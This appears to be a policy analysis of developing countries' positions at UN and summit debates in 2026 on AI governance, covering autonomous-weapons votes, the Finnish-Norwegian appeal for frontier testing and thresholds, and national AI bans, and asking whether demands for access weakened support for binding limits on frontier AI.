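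Dar then warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few countries or companies set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". He said that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or governments could not be the ones to decide how to manage them.

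Dar, a serving minister, applied the entrenchment argument to limits on frontier development in the Security Council. His statement is the best evidence that developing governments hold this view at all. But he objected only to a slowdown that a few would design and others would have to obey, and his reasoning supports a ceiling that applies equally to everybody.

Dar went further than most speakers towards accepting limits on what AI can do. He called human control at every stage of AI's design and development the "foremost priority". In Geo News's paraphrase, he said humans had to remain in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI systems' future capabilities. He did not propose a red line, since he named no capability that states should forbid, but his remarks suggest he did not see all capability limits as a Northern trick.

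Pakistan had raised the same two concerns a year earlier, before any company had proposed pacing. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the country's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control. Pakistan's worry about exclusion therefore predated Dar's reply to Amodei, and the government had already combined it with support for a prohibition, although the 2025 debate was mostly about military uses.

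Pakistan has its own experience of technology controls. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exempted India from its strictest rule in 2008, has not exempted Pakistan. Dar did not mention this, but Pakistani diplomats probably had it in mind when they wrote the speech about gatekeepers.

Dar's conditions may be very hard to meet. He wanted countries to settle all questions about developing and deploying AI in open UN forums with universal participation. The United States had already rejected global governance of AI, and even if it had not, a negotiation among 193 governments could take years. A state risks little by praising a slower pace if it will accept one only from a body that is unlikely to agree on it. But Dar had a practical point, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls alongside the slowdown, which is close to the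 combination Dar described.

Pakistan also promoted a competing organisation, the China-led cooperation body WAICO. Dar noted that Pakistan was a founding member and presented WAICO as a step towards developing AI "for good, and for all".

### Requests for a share and a say

Most of the other reported speeches were about who benefits from AI and who writes the rules. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, used nearly the same phrase a day later and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Both were probably drawing on the UN's common vocabulary, so their words are weaker evidence of what either government would do in a negotiation.

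The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", nor simply receive standards that they had not adequately helped to shape. She was objecting to the way other countries make rules, so she could still accept a strict rule that her government had helped to write.

Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that since no country would escape AI's effects, all of them should get a chance to influence its rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules for both developing and deploying AI. Including development matters because rules on deployment alone would leave frontier companies free to build what they liked.

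Lamola wanted African countries to process more of their minerals at home, and Suminwa Tuluka connected AI infrastructure to cobalt, which her country mines more of than any other. Both seem to have wanted to trade minerals for a place in the AI industry. In the proposals modelled on the ozone treaty, developing countries would instead offer to accept limits. Cobalt does not give much bargaining power, since most of it goes into batteries rather than chips.

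Malaysia already hosts data centres, but its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that the Global South should do more than host them for a technology that others control, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. Data centres consume water, land and electricity in the host country while most of the profit goes abroad. Slower development of frontier AI might ease that pressure a little, though he did not make this argument.

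Laos asked for local technical capacity and respect for national priorities, Saudi Arabia described the capacity-building centres it is setting up, and Cameroon linked access to technology with reform of the world's financial system. These speeches are further evidence that governments put access first, and the reported remarks do not mention limits on frontier AI.

### Who asked for international rules

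President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and asked governments to move faster towards a UN convention. Türkiye is outside the G77, but UNCTAD classifies it as a developing country. Erdoğan's was the clearest reported request for a binding agreement, but the convention's content is unknown. It could ban self-replicating models, or it could repeat the general human-rights duties of the Council of Europe's treaty without limiting capabilities.

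Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He called failure to regulate big technology companies and AI an unforgivable omission, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Like Dar, Lula objected to concentrated power, but he feared that the powerful would escape restrictions altogether, while Dar feared that they would use restrictions against everyone else.

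John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crossed every border. His position makes sense for a country of fewer than half a million people, whose laws would have little effect on frontier AI companies. He wanted international rules, but he also warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere.

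### The Finland and Norway appeal

On 21 September, the day before the general debate began, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for governments to sign. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, report serious incidents to one another and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

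The appeal includes no bans. It does not require companies to withhold models that fail their tests. If a model crossed a threshold, states would meet, but the signatories left open whether that meeting could order anyone to stop. The red-lines campaign, by comparison, wanted prohibitions with robust enforcement.

Still, any capability limit would need testing, thresholds and verification to work, so signing the appeal is hard to reconcile with believing that such limits are a trap for latecomers.

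The signatories also promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This addresses the concern Dar raised two days later, but only as an intention. The second request offers practical help, because a regulator in Nairobi who can evaluate a model depends less on what its developer or a foreign government says about it. The appeal does not mention money for this. It also does not cover access to the means of building frontier AI, which India and the Emirates care about most. A country could benefit from AI through a foreign company's servers without getting any closer to having its own model.

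The 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By UNCTAD's classification, seven of the 20 are developing countries:

- Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, through their presidents;
- Singapore, through its prime minister;
- Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, through their foreign ministers.

Five of these seven belong to the G77, less than 4% of its members. None is a least developed country and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria were also missing from the first list, although all but Brazil had accepted the idea of thresholds in Seoul. Nobody has published a list of the governments that the organisers approached, so the absent governments could have refused, been delayed by paperwork or not been invited. Hindustan Times noted that other leaders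 could still add their names.

The Emirates' signature is the most informative. The country backs its own model developers, and a researcher at one of them had objected to a freeze, yet its foreign minister signed a call for mandatory testing and capability thresholds. Either the government does not see these measures as a threat to its developers, or it expects the developers to pass the tests. This fits the view that followers object to freezes and exclusive licences more than to oversight itself.

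South Africa shows that a government can support the appeal and seek technological development without weakening either request. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the appeal on 21 September, and three days later Lamola asked the Assembly for an African stake in the rules and more technological development on the continent.

### How many governments objected

The table sorts the developing countries, other than China, whose positions appear in that week's reports or in the appeal's first list. South Africa and Türkiye appear twice.

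| Position in September 2026 | Governments |
|---|---|
| Against regulating AI in advance | Argentina |
| Dismissed fear of AI, with no view on limits | Nigeria |
| Defended the right to national models, with no view on limits | India |
| Open to pacing if all countries help to decide | Pakistan |
| Asked for a share of the technology or a say in its rules | Bangladesh, Barbados, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laos, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa |
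| Asked for regulation or international rules | Belize, Brazil, Türkiye |
| Signed the call for testing, verification and thresholds | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |

Of these twenty governments, only Pakistan, which also supported guardrails, made the entrenchment argument about limits on frontier AI. Malaysia, Belize and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a related fear of depending on decisions made elsewhere, but did not say that limits would cause this dependence.

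Only Argentina rejected regulation in advance, for reasons unrelated to the technological gap. Readers who take Nigeria's "paranoia" as a rejection of limits could count two. Eleven of the twenty states wanted some form of international rules or oversight: Pakistan, Barbados, Belize, Brazil and the seven that signed the appeal. None objected to a particular capability limit, but nobody had proposed one to them.

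Twenty is a small sample. More than sixty of the 128 statements that mentioned AI must have come from G77 members, even if every speaker from outside the group mentioned it, and the press quoted only about a quarter of that number. Journalists also choose striking sentences, so they are more likely to quote a minister who denounces paranoia than one who wants more training for civil servants. This would tend to exaggerate hostility. Few rejections turned up even so, which is a modest reason to think they were rare.

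Speeches in the general debate have other weaknesses as evidence. A leader has about fifteen minutes to cover AI along with wars, debt and UN reform. Leaders are also speaking partly to audiences at home or to investors. Milei was trying to attract investors, and Shettima was promoting Nigeria's young engineers. None of the speakers was responding to a draft treaty, so they did not have to say what they would give up for a limit or what they would want in return. Signing the appeal was nearly as easy as giving a speech, because it placed no duties on the leaders who signed.

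It is also unclear how well speeches predict negotiators' instructions. Foreign ministers' staff write most of the speeches, while a treaty on frontier AI would involve ministries of technology, defence and trade, whose officials may disagree. The September statements are therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to argue in public than of how they would vote.

### What changed by November

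Two months later, the positions had changed very little. In Bridgetown, Mottley raised access to AI and human control of frontier models together. On 24 November, India and Brazil voted for Russia's draft on wider access. The vote let India support access internationally without taking a position on how fast frontier AI should advance.

Dar's warning about gatekeepers had meanwhile become more concrete. The American chip rule of 19 November required licences for sales to Singapore and, in most cases, the Emirates, both of which had signed the September appeal. The US government was worried about diverted chips, not runaway AI, so the rule is not evidence of a safety agenda turning into exclusion, but it does show how easily one government can restrict other countries' access without asking them.

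Pakistan returned to the subject on 24 November, in a Security Council debate about resolving conflicts. Its representative, Syed Haider Shah, again wanted developing countries to take part in the "democratic, inclusive and equitable" development of new technologies, Anews reported. This time he added that humans must keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons and that nobody should ever use AI to target nuclear command and communications systems. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so these limits would also constrain its own armed forces.

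## Prohibitions that developing states have supported

Many countries besides Pakistan wanted to forbid some military uses of AI. By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Only about 60 UN members are outside the G77, so at least roughly 70 of these countries must belong to it. Their support suggests that they do not object to prohibitions as such.

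### Votes on autonomous weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if the pilot decides when to fire, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore prohibit a use rather than limit AI capabilities.

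The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armies that use them must still distinguish civilians from fighters. Most supporters of a treaty want further rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and to restrict the rest. Many campaigners would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people.

Austria and a group of states from several regions have put a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly every year since 2023. The First Committee votes on it in the autumn and the full Assembly in December.

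| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | General Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | Due in December |

The small changes from year to year mostly reflect attendance. In 2024, for instance, the resolution gained five votes between the committee and the Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, traces them to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Even if every state outside the G77 had voted in favour that year, G77 members would still have cast more than 100 of the 166 votes.

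The early resolutions, however, asked for very little. In 2023 states requested a report on governments' views. In 2024 they opened informal talks in New York to every UN member, and 96 states attended the following May. In 2025 they called for the experts in Geneva to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) shows that this wording disappointed campaigners. Voting for a report did not mean accepting a ban. The committee's 2026 vote is better evidence of support, because by then the text called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

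Latin American governments did much of the work of promoting a treaty. Twelve of the 31 states that sponsored the 2025 resolution were Latin American or Caribbean, but only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African. In February 2023, nine months before the first UN vote, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in Belén, where more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. West African states made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Neither statement made a treaty conditional on finance or technology transfer.

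The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents in November 2023. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Nine of these thirteen states belong to the G77, if China is included, and none is in Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific. Most of the South voted for the resolution, although the list of dissenters alone might suggest that the South was resisting a Northern proposal.

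### How consensus shaped the Geneva mandate

The detailed talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and prohibit blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a decision that the other 127 want. Human Rights Watch (2024) accused a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using this rule to block treaty negotiations.

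On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, an expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements describe what counts as such a weapon and call for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The experts did not decide whether the instrument should be binding. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

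At a preparatory meeting a week later, the delegates explained what they wanted next, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate, and Panama doubted the value of more meetings that would repeat ten years of discussion. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. The American delegate said the group needed more time and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply existing law.

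The full review conference met from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, and three of them (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) are developing countries. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The organisers had cancelled several meetings that week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

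The compromise gives the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. According to the conference president, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. Any party will again be able to block the draft in 2028.

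Supporters could also use Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties, or 65 states, can have a negotiating conference called that is open to every country. By August, 66 parties had told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate from its text, one more than a majority, but some of them may not favor this route. South Africa warned against moving the talks outside the convention because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. Panama wanted to explore Article 8.

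### India and the other exceptions

Among developing countries, India's objections matter most here because it has both a large army and a growing AI industry. In *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2026), India nonetheless called human judgement in military AI essential and repeated that people would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. As chair of the Geneva expert group in 2017, India also helped to produce guiding principles for autonomous weapons.

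But India was reluctant to turn these principles into a treaty. At the September meeting its ambassador asked for enough time to continue deliberating, and said that any future framework should not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use" of emerging technologies. He also warned against stigmatising them and pointed out that countries face different security conditions. The press did not name India among the November opponents, although the outcome was closer to India's request than to South Africa's.

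Security probably explains much of this caution. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, and it exchanged drone attacks with Pakistan in May 2025. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, recommends protecting the country's "technological independence and defence readiness" while upholding the laws of war. The aim of technological independence resembles India's position on civilian AI, where it also wants freedom to build its own systems.

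Pakistan faces a similar threat but has reached the opposite conclusion. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before most other governments had a position. A ban that bound both countries would restrain India more, because India has the larger defence budget and technology industry, so Pakistan's position may reflect strategy as well as principle. China's position is between the two. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

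Mali and Niger are harder to explain by their own weapons plans, because neither has an industry that could build advanced autonomous weapons. Both have military governments that turned to Russia for security help, so they may simply have followed its vote. (They had also announced that they were leaving the West African regional bloc before its members met in Freetown.)

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. Mexico was among the proposers, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them: the United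 States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

Argentina, the Central African Republic and Burundi had no nuclear command systems to protect. Argentina's vote fits President Milei's dislike of regulation and his alignment with Washington. The Central African Republic has relied on Russian fighters for years. Burundi's reason is unclear, but on the same day it also voted against a much milder resolution on military AI that 167 states supported.

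### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

Developing countries have already written one disarmament treaty over the objections of the states that would have to disarm. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies did not take part.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the campaign for nuclear negotiations, and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over them. Four of the six were also among the seven countries that proposed treaty talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The decisive difference was that the nuclear conference could settle disputes by vote, so a country that stayed away or disagreed could not stop the others from finishing.

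The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. It forbids them to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not required any state to dismantle a warhead. Most members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by joining.

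The nuclear weapons ban covers building and keeping the weapons as well as using them, which makes it a closer precedent for limits on AI capabilities than the autonomous weapons talks are. More than a hundred developing countries agreed that nobody should have these weapons, however carefully their owners promised to handle them. Still, a nuclear warhead is easier to separate from peaceful technology than an AI model's dangerous abilities are from its useful ones. The treaty's preamble also says that nothing in it affects its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

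### The UNESCO recommendation

In 2021, all of UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that says "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." A group of 24 experts from around the world, chaired by the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, wrote the first draft, which governments then negotiated.

The word "should" is not binding. UNESCO's members could have adopted a binding convention but chose a recommendation, which requires much less. Each government has to submit the text to its competent national authorities, usually within a year, and later report to UNESCO on what it has done. UNESCO can publish the reports and advise the government, but it cannot punish a country for running a social scoring system.

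The recommendation also does not define mass surveillance, so governments can claim to comply with it. An interior minister can, for example, describe a city's facial-recognition cameras as a targeted measure against crime. China, which has more surveillance cameras than any other country, joined the other member states in adopting the text.

UNESCO's text is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a binding ban on surveillance. But it does count against the idea that developing states object to the language of prohibition, since any of them could have insisted on softer wording during the negotiations, and they accepted a sentence ruling out two uses of AI that governments themselves would be the most likely to want.

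### National bans

Some developing countries have gone further and written prohibitions into their own laws. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, forbids using AI to deceive people systematically by imitating real people or events, or to exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children and the elderly. It also bans faked content that seriously threatens national security. This ban could be used to protect an election or to silence the government's critics, depending on who applies it. The law does not cover systems used solely for defence or security.

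Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. The systems it bans include those that manipulate people without their awareness, score them on their social behaviour, or read their emotions without consent. The country's president later signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for testing and thresholds.

In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a longer list of prohibitions. It would ban social scoring by public authorities, software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, and autonomous weapons. It would also ban police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which could amend the list.

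The lists resemble the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, and legislators seem to have borrowed from it freely. This is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of Northern rules. Legislators may find it easier to copy a foreign rule than to accept one in a treaty, because they can later change a rule they copied.

Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's bans are a bigger commitment than a UN vote because they apply to the countries' own companies and, outside the exempted areas, their own officials. These governments have mostly been prepared to forbid fraud, manipulation and abuse of personal data, and none of the listed bans limits how capable an AI system can be.

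### What civil society groups in the South wanted to prohibit

Civil-society groups asked governments to take prohibitions of this kind to the Global Dialogue. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (April 2026), the Global South Alliance described agreed definitions of its human-rights red lines as a critical outcome for the first meeting. It also asked for a shared understanding of how to put moratoria into practice, citing a 2021 report from the UN human rights office. Authorities could lift a moratorium once adequate safeguards existed.

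Before the July meeting, the Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed moratoria on systems such as those used for mass surveillance and intimate deepfakes, meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent. The moratoria would apply to developing, selling, buying and using such systems and to moving them across borders. Otherwise, companies could test a harmful product in a country with weak protections, which the coalition calls "ethics dumping".

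A moratorium on development could work rather like a capability limit. A company can build a good image-recognition model without intending it for mass surveillance, so a rule about purpose might not cover the model. But users can make intimate deepfakes with a general image model whatever its developer intended, so a strict moratorium might require the developer to remove that ability before releasing the model, or to withhold it.

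The same groups had little interest in the dangers that prompted the 2025 call for red lines. The Global South Alliance criticised earlier summits for a narrow focus on "AI safety" and said that lived realities should shape governance more than "hypothetical future risks". In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Forum and the Alliance put five demands at the top, including an end to corporate impunity and fairer sharing of data's benefits, but not the moratorium they also supported.

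These groups do not represent governments, and they want to suspend some systems that governments own. Vietnam's exemption for security systems, for example, would be hard to reconcile with the groups' position on surveillance.

### What the supported prohibitions have in common

The prohibitions differ in who would have to change their behaviour, how they treat civilian technology and who drafted them.

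| Prohibition | Who would have to change most | Effect on civilian technology | Who led the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, still under discussion | A small number of military powers | Slight, though India worries about research | Austria and Latin American states pushed for it; a Dutch diplomat chaired the experts |
| AI in nuclear command, non-binding | Nuclear-armed states | None | Mexico and others |
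| Nuclear weapons, binding on members | Nuclear-armed states, none of which joined | Protects peaceful nuclear energy | Four developing countries, Austria and Ireland |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance, non-binding | Any government that uses them | Rules out two uses | Experts from all regions, then UNESCO's members |
| National bans | Domestic agencies and companies | Rules out the listed uses | National officials, often following the EU |

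States' support for the three military prohibitions depends a good deal on what they would have to give up. Most supporters would give up nothing they have or could soon build, while the leading opponents would lose weapons. Türkiye and Israel also fit this pattern, since both make and export military drones and abstained in 2023.

What states stand to lose does not fully explain their positions on prohibitions. Brazil and South Africa have their own arms industries and still want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mali and Niger had almost nothing to lose but voted against the first resolution. For small states, a relationship with a powerful ally may matter more than the content of the rule.

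In the civilian cases, governments accepted prohibitions that would affect their own conduct, but they limited how much those prohibitions could restrict them. UNESCO cannot enforce its recommendation, and Vietnam exempted its security services. Accepting a binding surveillance ban without exceptions would have been much stronger evidence that these governments support prohibitions even when doing so requires a large sacrifice.

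The cases fit better with an explanation based on how the texts treat civilian technology. None of the supported texts would stop a country from using AI in its hospitals, farms or schools, or from building a better model for those purposes. India's main reservation about civilian technology was that a rule on weapons might come to restrict research.

Who drafted a prohibition seems to matter least to whether developing states support it. They took the lead on the nuclear ban, but they also voted for resolutions drafted with Austria, copied European bans, and co-sponsored the 2024 American text that asked states to give up AI uses incompatible with human rights. The Congolese and Pakistani ministers who demanded a part in writing the rules were probably sincere, but many governments have supported a rule written elsewhere when its content suited them.

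A narrow capability limit, such as a ban on self-replicating models, would resemble the military prohibitions in whom it burdens and in having little effect on civilian technology. A government that voted against autonomous weapons would have little obvious reason to oppose it. A general ceiling on capability would be more like the rule that India fears.

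## Whether these priorities weakened support for binding limits

By December 2026, no government appears to have formally submitted a proposal for a binding ban on a frontier AI capability. Developing states therefore had no such proposal to vote down, and any effect of their priorities must have come earlier, in what diplomats discussed, drafted or decided not to attempt.

### The nearest thing to a treaty proposal

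Singapore, a G77 member, came closest of any government to proposing binding limits on frontier AI. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* explains that such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN climate convention did, and leaves precise obligations for later. Balakrishnan wanted testing before deployment and "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do". He also thought countries might need an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

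But he did not say which capabilities should be forbidden, and he did not circulate a draft. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he also said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models.

Campaigners went further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He wanted every country to impose the halt at once through its own laws, so even this proposal was not a draft treaty.

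Developing countries' priority on access could have weakened support for binding limits even though no one proposed any, because diplomats often drop ideas they expect to fail. There are four ways this priority could have weakened support or given others an excuse not to propose limits.

### Agenda time

When delegates discuss training programmes, they have less time to discuss self-replicating models. An organiser's account of leaving limits off an agenda to make room for development would be good evidence that this competition for time mattered.

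There is no account of access to AI dominating the Global Dialogue in Geneva. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* listed both safe AI development and developing countries' capacity gaps among the Dialogue's subjects. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Sidgel (2026), a participant who runs a digital-rights group in Nepal, reports broad agreement in Geneva on the need for a global framework but complains that the realities of developing countries received less attention. This is only one person's impression, but it is not what one would expect if access had dominated the meeting.

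The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 is a better test of whether development priorities weakened support for binding limits, because safety did not compete with development for space on the agenda. Still, no government proposed a ban, although the meeting was a briefing and gave them little opportunity to do so.

The summits offer more support for the idea that access displaced limits, because access rose to the top of the agenda in Paris as the thresholds planned in Seoul disappeared. Some scholars would welcome this change. Cai and Guan list moving AI governance away from "narrow risk control" and towards promoting development as one way Southern states can gain room for manoeuvre. But the ministers in Seoul had addressed both access and limits. Developing countries' priorities clearly changed what governments discussed, but it is much less clear that a limit would otherwise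 have advanced.

### Softer texts

None of the public drafts of the Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution contained a capability limit, though negotiators did remove related provisions, such as the commitment to adhere to UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Showing that developing states weakened a text would require a draft with a limit, a later draft without it, and a record of who asked for the change.

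The same negotiators also weakened the promises on finance and technology transfer, which the G77 wanted most. A group strong enough to strike out whatever it disliked should have been able to protect those promises. The word "safe", which was dropped in New Delhi, had come from an Indian working group.

This evidence counts against the idea that developing states softened the texts, but not decisively. In talks that run on consensus, a delegation can privately warn the drafters that a sentence will cause trouble, so developing states could have had a small effect that doesn't appear in the public record.

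### Votes and signatures

Vote counts are available, but none of the votes was on a capability limit. The November vote on Russia's draft was about access and procedure. The closest substitute for a vote on limits is the list of leaders who first signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for testing, verification and thresholds.

Just under 4% of the G77's members were on that list of signatories, compared with about 25% of UN members outside the group (fifteen of roughly 60). On this measure, countries outside the G77 were more than six times as likely to sign, and this gap is the clearest indication of weaker support in the South.

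Two Nordic governments ran the appeal, however, and may well have approached their usual partners first. Many countries with more influence over frontier AI than Chad or Laos also did not sign. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, a report from an Albanian-language news site, lists South Korea and Japan among them. The missing signatures from the Global South made the appeal look less universal, but they did not stop a treaty, because the signatories had not proposed one.

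The sponsors evidently expected some suspicion from developing countries, since they promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. None of them has said that they left out a ban because they feared the G77's reaction, and fear of the American reaction would explain the omission just as well.

### A reason for the leading powers to refuse

A leading power might also use developing countries' demands as a reason to reject limits. The best evidence would be an American or Chinese official saying that these countries wanted too much in return for their support, or withdrawing an offer after hearing their demands.

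Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a loosely related point in the Security Council in September 2026. According to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express, he wanted UN bodies to concentrate on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity" instead of creating a global regulatory scheme. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that he also invited allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

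The G77 asks for capacity and benefits, so its priorities gave Washington something to offer in place of rules. This is the most plausible of the four effects. But Kratsios had already rejected rules when he offered capacity as an alternative, and he did not blame developing countries for the rejection. No government is reported to have dropped a demand for limits in return for American help.

### What the United States refused

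Kratsios had given the Security Council much the same answer a year earlier, in September 2025, when he rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, noted the change of tone from earlier American statements. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI caused disasters, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with them.

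Kratsios explained his objection more fully in New Delhi five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local", and that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control.

The United States did not change its position after the attack on Hugging Face in July. In September 2026 Kratsios told the Council that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He pointed to his government's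 domestic work, including tests of new models with the companies that build them. A day earlier, President Trump had described AI as a race in which the United States was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

These reasons concern sovereignty, innovation and the contest with China. The G77 could have dropped every request for finance without answering any of them. (On sovereignty, Kratsios and the G77 sound rather alike, since both want governments to keep control of their own AI policies.)

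If developing countries' reluctance ever made a difference, it was more likely in 2023 and 2024, when the United States still supported international work on AI safety. But eleven developing countries besides China backed the Bletchley declaration, and ten signed the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds. The United States was not pressing for a treaty then either. The American statements that Wasil and Durgin collected in 2024 include plans for common standards, alliances with like-minded countries and a network of safety institutes, but no proposal for a binding limit on capabilities.

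### What China offered

CNews reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered Kratsios by calling for a global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures. He said AI should not become "rich countries' and rich people's game", and that technology giants should submit to regulation by law. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This is consistent with China's 2023 initiative, which supported discussing an international institution to govern AI.

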